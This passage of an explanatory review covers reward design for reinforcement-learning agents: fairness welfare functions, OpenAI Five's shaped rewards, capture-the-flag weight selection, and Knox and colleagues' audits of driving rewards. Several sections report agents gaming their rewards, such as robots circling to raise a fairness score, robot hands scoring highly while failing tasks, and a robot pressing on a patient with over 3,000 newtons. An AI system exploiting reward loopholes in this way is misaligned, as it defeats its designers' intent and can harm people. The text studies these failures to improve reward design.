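| 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 20.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest for the first outcome, max-min is highest for the third, and the other two functions are highest for the second. None is highest for the empty outcome. Zimmer and colleagues require a fair welfare function to treat all agents alike, to rise when someone gains and nobody loses, and to rise when a better-off agent passes some of its return to a worse-off one. Max-min fails the second condition because it gives returns of 4.5 and 9 the same score as returns of 4.5 and 4.5.

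A welfare function still sets how much output to give up for equality. With these Gini weights, taking 1 from the better-off agent is worthwhile if the worse-off agent receives more than 0.5 of it. Under proportional fairness, doubling one agent's return makes up for halving another's. Its logarithms require positive returns, so Zimmer and colleagues couldn't use this kind of function for waiting times.

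The method trains each agent to improve the welfare of the whole team. Agents estimate how their actions change their own returns and share these estimates. The method then weights each estimate by how much the welfare function would rise if that agent's return increased slightly. Under proportional fairness, agents with returns of 10 and 2 get weights of 1/10 and 1/2, so a small gain for the agent with the lower return counts five times as much.

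Zimmer and colleagues also found that one policy was not enough, so they gave each agent two. The self-oriented policy learns to raise the agent's own return, and the team-oriented policy learns to raise welfare. The team-oriented policy receives the action suggested by the self-oriented policy, along with the returns of nearby agents, so an agent that has fallen behind can follow the suggestion. An agent has to know how to collect a resource before it can learn to share it, so early in training it mostly follows its self-oriented policy. The probability that it does so falls steadily to zero by the halfway point.

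In the game with growing agents, this arrangement did better on both output and equality than training a single policy on the same welfare function. In traffic with nine intersections, it had the lowest waiting times.

### Fairness at every step and over an episode

The results above depend on what period the designer measures. If the two agents take turns at the machine for ten steps, their totals are equal at 5 each, but on every step one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.

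| Behaviour | Total minus twice the gap, added up step by step | The same score for the ten-step totals | Product of the ten-step totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | −10 | 10 | 25 |
| One agent keeps the machine | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty applies to each step separately, taking turns scores as badly as keeping the machine, and leaving it idle scores best. Applying the product to each step doesn't help either, because the product is zero for all three behaviours.

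Measuring fairness only at the end can be too lenient, though. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. If one country gets all of its doses in the first two months, the final totals are equal, but people in the other country have waited longer for protection. The paper therefore also defines fairness at regular intervals, at every step, or after certain events, such as each millionth dose.

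Averaging over many episodes can also hide unfairness. Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected returns. If the two agents toss a coin before each episode and the winner keeps the machine throughout, each expects 5 out of 10. The welfare score is then the same as for taking turns, even though the loser gets nothing in that episode.

Fairness over an episode requires memory, because the right action depends on what each recipient has already received as well as on the current state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two recipients have totals of 10 and 2, and the agent has one more unit to give. The Gini score here is the smaller total plus half the larger, so giving the unit to the second recipient scores 8 and giving it to the first scores 7.5. If the totals are 2 and 10 in the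 same state, the unit should go to the first recipient instead, so an agent that sees only the current state can't choose correctly in both cases.

The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the state. The program can then reward each step with the change in the welfare score. Apart from discounting, this is equivalent to giving a single reward for the final result.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025) point out in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* that the totals can make learning harder. After 1,000 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 each, an agent's total can take 1,001 values, so there are about a million combinations with two agents and 10¹² with four. Kumar and Yeoh instead discount past rewards by a factor γₚ at each step. They present this as new for learning fair behaviour, although Hughes and colleagues had already used the same kind of discounted total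 in their inequality penalties. If no reward exceeds 1, a discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γₚ), which is 10 for γₚ = 0.9, however long the episode lasts. In their experiments, agents learned fair policies with discounted totals but failed with undiscounted ones as episodes became longer.

Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice uses the machine alone for ten steps before Bob arrives, and from then on whoever has the lower total goes next. If the totals count all past use equally, Bob gets the next ten steps. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's total has decayed to 6.5 when Bob arrives, so he gets only five steps before they start taking turns, and Alice stays about five steps ahead. Whether that is fair depends on whether Bob had any claim to the machine before he arrived.

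### A fairness penalty in the training objective

La Malfa and colleagues return to an added term, but they put it in the objective of the training method instead of the reward. Their Fair-PPO extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change a policy. It subtracts

λ(α|G₁ − G₀| + β|V₁ − V₀|)

from PPO's usual objective. G₁ and G₀ are the average returns of two groups in the last episode, such as people with and without an impairment, and V₁ and V₀ are the average returns the program expects them to get from now on. The penalty therefore covers both past and expected differences.

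In a simulated hospital, three agents assigned patients to wards, sent escorts to those who needed help moving, and transferred doctors between wards. The fairest version of Fair-PPO reduced the gap in rewards between impaired and other patients from 6.83 under ordinary PPO to 5.31, but it treated 69 patients a day instead of 106. Another version reduced the gap only to 6.62 but treated as many patients as PPO. The method of Zimmer and colleagues had a larger gap, 9.10, but treated 240 patients.

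An absolute gap can shrink because both groups receive less, and here the number of patients treated fell by 35% while the gap fell by 22%. It isn't clear that the penalty caused either change. In a second comparison in the same hospital, ordinary PPO treated only 64 patients a day, so the difference between 106 and 69 could be variation between training runs. Also, G₁ and G₀ are fixed numbers once an episode is over, and subtracting a fixed number from an objective doesn't change the update, so the effect of the backward-looking part depends on how the program applies it.

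### Fairness added at deployment

Siddique and colleagues adjust a trained policy's choices at deployment without changing the policy itself. They study a single agent with several objectives, such as harvesting four crops, rather than a team. The agent first learns to maximise the total. A second network then learns from recorded behaviour how much each action would add to the Gini score, given the rewards so far. The program multiplies each action's probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

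A designer can thus change the balance between output and fairness by changing λ, without retraining the policy. But the program needs separate rewards for each objective during use, and a new welfare function requires a new scoring network. The original policy also limits what the adjustment can do. Suppose the policy has two actions and chooses the fairer one 1% of the time. If the fairness scores are 1 for that action and −1 for the other, λ = 1 raises the fairer action's probability to only 7%. Setting λ = 3 raises it to 80%, but the fairness scores then largely override what the policy learned about the task.

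In a conservation task with two species, the adjusted policies had the most equal populations and protected the rarer species best, with competitive total rewards. The harvesting results were weaker:

| PPO policy | Total reward | Inequality | Reward from the worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the total | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Same policy, adjusted at deployment | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini score | 483 | 0.28 | 52.12 |

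On this scale, an inequality of 1 means that one crop supplied nearly everything. The adjustment lowered inequality and raised the total, but the worst crop still yielded almost nothing. Training on the Gini score from the start raised the worst crop to 52.12, but the total was 31% lower than the original. In a navigation task with three kinds of resources, training for fairness reduced the total much less. The policy trained on the Gini score collected 57.05 of its scarcest resource and 280 in total, while the adjusted policy collected 0.22 and 296.

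## Game teams trained on many small rewards and judged by wins

Researchers judged most of the fairness methods above by measures closely related to the training rewards. Competitive games allow a more independent check, because researchers can train agents on many small rewards and then count how often the agents win. Two large projects did this, one in the battle game Dota 2 and one in capture the flag.

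### The reward for OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight until one team destroys the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network each control a hero. The network learned by playing against itself and its earlier versions, and in April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0.

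The intended goal was to win, but a single win or loss gives little information about which of 20,000 decisions helped. The researchers therefore also rewarded events that players generally consider good or bad. They set the values at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
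| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero in the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero in the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |
| Each second outside an assigned lane | −0.15 | The hero outside its lane |

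The −0.6 reward for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that a kill also brings. Without it, the total reward for a kill would be too large.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees don't apply. The term for a hero's health is close to the potential-based form, since a hero that loses health and soon recovers it gets almost no net reward. The term for gold isn't, because a hero keeps the reward when it spends or loses the gold.

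### Subtracting the opponents' reward and scaling over time

Rewards for gold and experience could encourage both teams to avoid fighting. If every hero on both sides collected 3,000 gold without fighting, each would receive a reward of 18, more than three times the reward for winning. The program therefore subtracts the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward. Heroes then gain nothing when both teams collect the same amount, and gain only by doing better than the other team.

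The next correction deals with the growing strength of the heroes. Late in a game, a hero can kill many enemies with one stroke, so most of the reward would come from the final phase and training would neglect the opening. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. A barracks is worth 6 at the start by this formula, 2.16 after 20 minutes and 0.78 after 40, while a win is always worth 5.

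The scaling also weakens a possible incentive to postpone victory. Suppose a team can win at any time, and each of its heroes collects 100 gold per minute more than the opponents while it waits. Even after the subtraction, waiting earns a reward of 0.6 per minute. By the end of training, OpenAI Five had a planning horizon of 14 minutes, so delaying a win by a minute lowers its discounted value by about 7%, or 0.34. Without the scaling, the team would do better to wait. By 40 minutes into the game, the scaling cuts the 0.6 to 0.08, and the team does better to finish.

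With a three-minute horizon, the same delay would reduce the discounted reward by 1.42, and the team would finish anyway. The problem therefore appears only when designers raise the discount factor, which they had good reason to do. In a post about an earlier training run, OpenAI describes raising it from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a future reward lost half its value over five minutes instead of 46 seconds. Berner and colleagues later found that resuming training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes increased the win rate.

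At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three main paths, or lanes, and fought whoever came. This earned high rewards at first but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To correct the habit, the researchers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. Early in a game, the penalty for a minute in the wrong lane is almost 9, nearly twice the reward for winning. An ablation later indicated that the lane assignments had brought little benefit.

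### Team spirit

Most of the rewards in the table go to one hero, which can set teammates against each other. A parameter called team spirit, written τ, controls how much they share. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself, losing 1 unit of reward, so that a teammate can collect 500 gold, which earns the teammate 3. The team gains 2 in total, or 0.4 per hero. Ignoring what the opponents gain, the sacrificing hero's reward is −1 at τ = 0, −0.58 at τ = 0.3 and +0.12 at τ = 0.8. It is positive only when τ is above about 0.71.

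Full sharing from the start would slow learning, because a hero would receive rewards for things its teammates did, a problem that difference rewards also address. OpenAI Five therefore began with τ = 0.3 and moved to full sharing (τ = 1) during training. In short test runs, beginners improved fastest with τ = 0, but 0.5 soon worked better. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best for skilled teams, though their test covered only early training.

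The order of such changes can matter. When the researchers trained a second team from scratch on the final version of the game, the agents sometimes got worse because of the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that a hero drops on dying and anyone can pick up. The first team had encountered it only after τ reached 1. The researchers suspect that when agents shared less of their rewards, the item made individual rewards too erratic to predict. When they banned it, the second team kept improving.

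### Training on wins alone

To see whether the small rewards were necessary, the researchers trained a team on wins and losses only. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating calculated from match results. Random play rates 0 on their scale, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A team rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

The team trained only on wins learned much more slowly than a team with the full reward, but it still reached 155 and so consistently beat the hand-written program, which surprised the researchers. It seemed weaker in the opening but good at coordinating fights near the end. The test was too small to show which reward would produce the better team after months of training. The wins-only team also had a planning horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, because it needed to connect early decisions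 with the result.

An accident showed that the full reward differed from the goal of winning. While debugging, a researcher set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Its total from the small rewards was about the same, so training on those rewards did little to encourage the change, even though it helped the team win.

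### Letting wins choose the weights

OpenAI Five's designers judged the team by wins but set its rewards by hand. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) also used wins to adjust the rewards. Their agents played capture the flag in teams of two, on maps that changed from match to match. The team that brought home more of the other side's flags in five minutes won.

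The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. The game's standard scoring gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and nothing for seven of the events. The researchers gave each of 30 agents its own weights for all 13 events. Good events always earned rewards and bad ones always earned penalties, but the initial sizes were drawn at random between 0.1 and 10.

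Training then ran in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, each agent plays thousands of matches with and against others of similar skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes its policy to earn more of its own weighted reward.
2. In the outer loop, the program rates every agent from its match results. From time to time it compares an agent with another one from the population and estimates how often each would win.
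3. If the agent does badly in this comparison, it copies the other's policy, reward weights and training settings.
4. The program then raises or lowers copied values by 20%, each with a probability of 5%. The agent trains for at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

An agent whose weights reward collecting points without winning tends to disappear from the population. Over time, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a flag doubled. At 20% per change, doubling a weight takes four increases.

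This search can correct the size of a weight but not its sign, since repeated changes of 20% never take a positive number below zero. It also favours weights that help soon, a greediness that Jaderberg and colleagues list as a limitation. The search could therefore choose a reward that teaches simple skills quickly over one that helps only after long training.

### What the ablation showed

The researchers trained several simpler versions for comparison. In one test, two agents collected flags without any opponents, a task they hadn't trained on.

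| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, weights chosen by wins | 23 |
| Same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of selecting the weights, and the result rises from 14 to 23 between them. Both versions let the population adjust other training settings. But the standard points ignore seven events that the third version rewarded or penalised from the start, so part of the gain may come from using more events rather than from selecting the weights. The network made a larger difference than the new rewards.

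In capture the flag, an agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. The discount factor may explain why this seems to contradict the Dota 2 result. The capture-the-flag agents used γ = 0.99 and made 15 decisions per second, so a win one minute away was discounted to about 0.0001 of its value. An agent trained this way can hardly learn from anything except the last seconds of a match. The failure is therefore weak evidence that wins alone are too rare a reward for this game.

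### Why wins are a good check, and what they miss

A program can read the winner of a match directly from the game, so OpenAI Five's developers could rate a new version about every two hours by having it play 750 games. Wins are also hard to fake, because a trick has to beat opponents who are trying to win.

Even so, a win rate depends on who plays and which games count as wins. When OpenAI opened its team to the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, and without them it is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether. In capture the flag, two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map after six hours of practice, by studying and avoiding the agents' usual routes. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games.

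Agents can also win for reasons that don't interest the designers. The capture-the-flag agents reacted faster and aimed more accurately than people. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports a further test in which the agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

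Fairness seldom has an outcome measure like wins. Designers first have to choose among several definitions, and usually no opponent resists when a team exploits the one they chose. The robots that circled to even out their distances raised their fairness score without making anyone else worse off. If an outer loop had selected reward weights by that score, it could have favoured weights that made the robots circle more.

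Safety is often hard to measure because the important events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a team crashes in fewer than one episode in 10,000, designers need about 30,000 episodes without a crash. They can run these in a simulator, but it counts only the kinds of harm built into it. For safety, designers therefore rely more on other checks, including some that examine the reward before training.

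### Rewards that programs search for or write

People still have to list the events when selection is by wins. *GOV-REK*, by Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024), automates more of the work by trying out many patterns of extra reward spread over a map. It trains each pattern briefly, drops the worst two-thirds, and gives the rest three times as much training. Starting with 27 patterns, four rounds take as much training as four patterns trained in full. Rana and colleagues say their patterns meet the conditions of potential-based shaping because they scale the rewards to a fixed total. Scaling alone doesn't ensure this, because an agent might still collect a small reward repeatedly, as the bicycle agent did.

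More recent systems have a language model write the reward as a program or score individual moves. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested move scoring in Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. A language model scored moves in advance, and the researchers stored 9,954 of its scores so that every learner used the same ones. They gave this reward to a small conventional network that learned from its own games, and to Qwen, a language model that learned from a teacher program's moves. They trained other copies of both on game results alone.

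| Test | Policy | Wins with game results only | Wins with generated reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 training runs, 180 games each | Conventional | 93 | 96 |
| | Qwen | 75 | 65 |
| All 10 training runs, retested, 200 games each | Conventional | 133 | 133 |
| | Qwen | 131 | 125 |

The first results suggest that the reward helped one kind of policy and harmed the other, although Qwen's whole deficit came from one training run. The ten lost games all followed the same sequence of moves, in which Qwen kept proposing a full column and the program substituted a legal move that missed an immediate win. In seven further runs, the generated reward raised Qwen's win rate twice, lowered it twice and made no difference three times, with changes of up to 17 percentage points in either direction.

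The logs also showed that Qwen had not learned from the reward in the way the researchers had described. A bad result should have discouraged the moves that led to it, but the program always gave the teacher's moves a positive weight, between 0.25 and 1.25 in the later runs. Qwen therefore still learned to copy those moves after a bad result, only less strongly. When Luan and colleagues trained Qwen on its own moves instead, it won 39 of 60 games without the generated reward and 33 with it. That difference comes from only three pairs of training runs, one of which was tied.

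The reward gave positive scores to 556 of 3,444 avoidable tactical errors. In the first runs, the program also found a stored score for only 34% of the conventional network's moves and 43% of Qwen's, and it added nothing to the reward for the others.

A separate test added a reward based on hand-written rules. Agents trained on game results alone won 57.2% of their games. Adding the reward lowered this to 46.7%, and adding it with the sign reversed lowered it to 2.8%. The agents clearly responded to the reward, but it didn't help them win. Comparing only the normal and reversed versions would have made the reward look very useful.

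In August 2026, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba proposed putting the language model's feedback into potential-based form so that bad scores don't change which policies are best. According to Luan and colleagues, the only training evidence for this proposal so far is a small test of whether the system runs.

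## Auditing driving rewards by hand

Designers can find some faults in a reward function without training an agent, by writing down a few outcomes and adding up the reward for each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published rewards used to train simulated cars. They reviewed 19 studies, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they asked the other nine research teams for details such as the discount factor and the length of a time step.

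The table lists their eight checks and the results.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Do better outcomes earn more? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference point | How much risk of a crash does the reward allow? | Far too much in all 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage a bad habit that appears in training? | 1 found |
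| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the behaviour looked right? | All 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out part of the task? | 9 of 10 did |

Failing one of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. For example, a progress reward that ignores passenger comfort may lead to violent acceleration. Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count damage to the car twice.

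Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely had shaping terms that encouraged habits such as steering straight, staying in the middle of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to avoid a pedestrian. None of the eight studies offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

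To check the preference order, the designer picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example in which the reward ranks the crash higher. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing has a total of 3, while a parked car has 0.

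Nine of the ten rewards allow this comparison. (In the tenth task, collisions appear to be impossible.) These are the undiscounted returns for five of them:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
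| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

Only the first two rewards rank the crash as the worst outcome. In the city task, the car earns 1 per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for wrecking itself completely, the same amount it earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. At the roundabout, the car loses 10 for a collision and earns that much in a fifth of a second at the best speed.

Arriving earns about twice as much as crashing halfway, so these rewards don't teach a car to crash on purpose. The wrong ranking of outcomes matters when the safe choice is to stop or slow down. In the city task, a cautious car that never crashes but runs out of time after 700 metres would earn about 700. A faster car that either arrives or crashes halfway would earn more on average as long as fewer than about 60% of its drives end in a crash.

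One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

### Finding the indifference point

A reward can put the three outcomes in the right order and still allow too much risk. The indifference-point check measures how much. The designer chooses a good outcome, a middling one and a bad one, here arriving, staying parked and crashing. The middling outcome is certain, and the alternative is a gamble that ends well with probability p and badly otherwise. The two have the same expected return when

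G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)].

If the car arrives more often than this, driving earns more than parking. (The wolf's break-even chance of a catch was the same kind of number.)

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then:

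- **Arrive:** 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- **Stay parked:** −100 × 0.01 = −1
- **Crash halfway:** −10 × 0.01 − 10 = −10.1

Driving and parking have equal expected rewards when the probability of completing a turn without a crash is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about one crash in every six turns.

Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point to a distance per crash to compare it with human drivers. At that point, the car completes 0.835/0.165 = 5.06 turns for every crash, plus half a turn on the attempt that ends in the crash. Each turn is 0.02 km, so the car drives 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per crash.

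The estimates for people are based on crashes reported to US police and assume that driving drunk makes a crash 37 times as likely. They imply about 75,000 km per crash for sober drivers aged 16 and 17, and about 2,000 km for drunk ones. The intersection reward therefore favours driving over parking even for a car that crashes about 18,000 times as often as a drunk driver of that age. The comparison is rough, since people don't report every bump and a turn is riskier than an average stretch of road, but these differences can hardly explain a factor of 18,000.

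The strictest of the nine rewards was the one for driving among pedestrians, from a system called LeTS-Drive. Its indifference point is 0.962, or 1.02 km per crash, which is still 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but its formula and its final result both require about −2,342.)

These results depend on how long the parked car waits. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1 from the reward for each second of waiting, and Knox and colleagues stop counting after 120 seconds. Without that cutoff, a car that waited for more than 39 minutes would score lower than one that hit a pedestrian at walking pace. At the intersection, the time limit rises from 20 to 60 seconds when something blocks the car's view, which raises the total penalty for parking from 1 to 3. If the turn still takes 4 seconds, driving then scores higher than parking as long as fewer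 than 35% of turns end in a crash, so the reward allows more risk when the car's view is blocked.

To match even the drunk teenager, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. A car still learning to drive might then learn to stay still, like the beginner wolf under a high crash penalty. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value during training. Knox's slides also warn about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. If every reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of a million counts no more than a bonus of 1 for arriving.

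### Looking for loopholes

The designer has to think of the right outcomes to compare, and a trained policy may find outcomes the designer missed. When a policy shows a bad habit, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the return of the recorded trajectory with that of the same trajectory with only the habit removed. If the recorded trajectory has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

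The only loophole they found was in the racing car's reward, which favoured the middle of the track. The car stayed there and so missed the fastest line through the bends. They suspect that the designers had already noticed more serious loopholes and adjusted their rewards to remove them.

A program can also search for situations that expose a fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes test roads to the designer, who then revises the reward. In one case, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated some of the most useful roads as easy, so testing only on busy roads could miss such faults.

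Loopholes also appear in rewards written by language models. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined two systems that write rewards for robot hands across 20 tasks. With 10.4% of one system's rewards and 4.7% of the other's, the robot earned a high reward while failing the task. Rewards that taught the robot nothing useful were more common, at 21.2% and 12.6%.

### Adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right

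Most designers write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed by trial and error can end up suited to one training program and one set of test conditions, and work badly elsewhere.

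Booth and colleagues tested this in a small game where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores each time. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The learning algorithm also made a large difference. With one reward, agents spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes under one algorithm, and 107 under another. This dependence on the training setup can also mislead an ablation. If designers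 have tuned the reward to the complete program, removing any part may lower the score even if that part wasn't useful in itself.

Thirty experts then designed rewards for the same game. For 53% of them, the best policy under their final reward was the wrong one in at least some layouts. Of the 22 experts whose rewards could be checked for overfitting, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

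A common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Most steps there earn 0.3, while an agent that walks nine steps to the food has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty.

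Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping term if they keep it separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if they learn something about what they want by observing the behaviour.

Designers can reply that they often have no other practical method. A reward for success alone may be too rare to learn from, and Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for judging a driving reward. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, 97% of the experts added guidance they didn't need. This doesn't refute the designers' reply, because all the algorithms available to the experts could learn from the true score.

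Recent systems automate the same process. A language model writes several rewards, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that they can reach high scores, but that a high score doesn't always mean good behaviour. The correlation between the benchmark's score and people's ratings of whether the robot had completed its task was 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Only two people rated the robots, and both had co-written the paper, but some of the failures are hard to dispute. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

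A video may not show such a force, so behaviour can look right when it isn't. Trial and error is useful for finding out what a policy can learn, but it doesn't replace checking the reward by hand, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and can be repeated after every change.

### Scoring agreement with people's rankings

The preference-order check gives only a pass or a fail for each pair of outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many pairs into one score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

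(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

A score of 1 means that the reward and the person agree on every pair, and −1 means that they disagree on every pair.

In the paper's driving example, arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A fourth option arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it earns 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above parking, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

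The score depends on which outcomes the person ranks. If the gamble were left out, the same reward would score a perfect 1, even though its indifference point is 50/60 = 0.83, almost the same as the intersection reward's. The score also weights every pair equally, so a mistake about a likely crash counts no more than one about a slightly late arrival. A high score is reassuring only if the ranked outcomes include the risks that matter.

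Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water game, with and without the score. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the game's true measure of success, which designers of real systems seldom have.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, and six of them saw the score after every change. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five, but the groups were small and results varied widely within them. Seeing the score saved little work, with an average of 44 adjustments compared with 50 without it. Agents trained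 on the simulator's standard reward landed successfully every time.

### Several cars on the road

All these calculations add up one car's rewards. With several cars, the designer first has to decide whose collisions count. If a car's penalty covers only its own collisions, it is not penalized for swerving and making two others crash. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars among those whose interests matter. They suggest measuring all costs and benefits in money and adding them up over everyone affected, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life.

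The indifference point rises when a car counts the other car's reward as well as its own. Suppose two cars each have the intersection reward, and the first is already crossing while the second decides whether to go. Their combined return is −0.2 if the second car waits, 1.6 if both get across and −20.2 if they collide. The indifference point is then 20/21.8 = 0.917, so going is worthwhile only if fewer than one attempt in 12 ends in a crash, compared with one in six when the second car counts only its own reward.

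Sharing the penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten cars keep their own rewards for time and arrival, but the designer averages collision penalties over the team. A car that hits a wall then loses 1 instead of 10. Its indifference point falls to 0.1/1.9 = 0.05, and driving earns more than parking until 95% of its attempts end in a crash. Giving every car the full penalty of 10 for each crash avoids this. Crashes that a car can't influence lower all three of its returns equally, so its indifference point stays at 0.835, although its reward becomes noisier.

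An outcome can also be good for one car and bad for another. If two cars reach a narrow bridge together, the people in each would prefer to go first. The preference-order check works for outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, such as both cars crossing safely, which everyone prefers to both crashing. For other outcomes, designers first need a rule for weighing one car's interests against another's, such as a welfare function.

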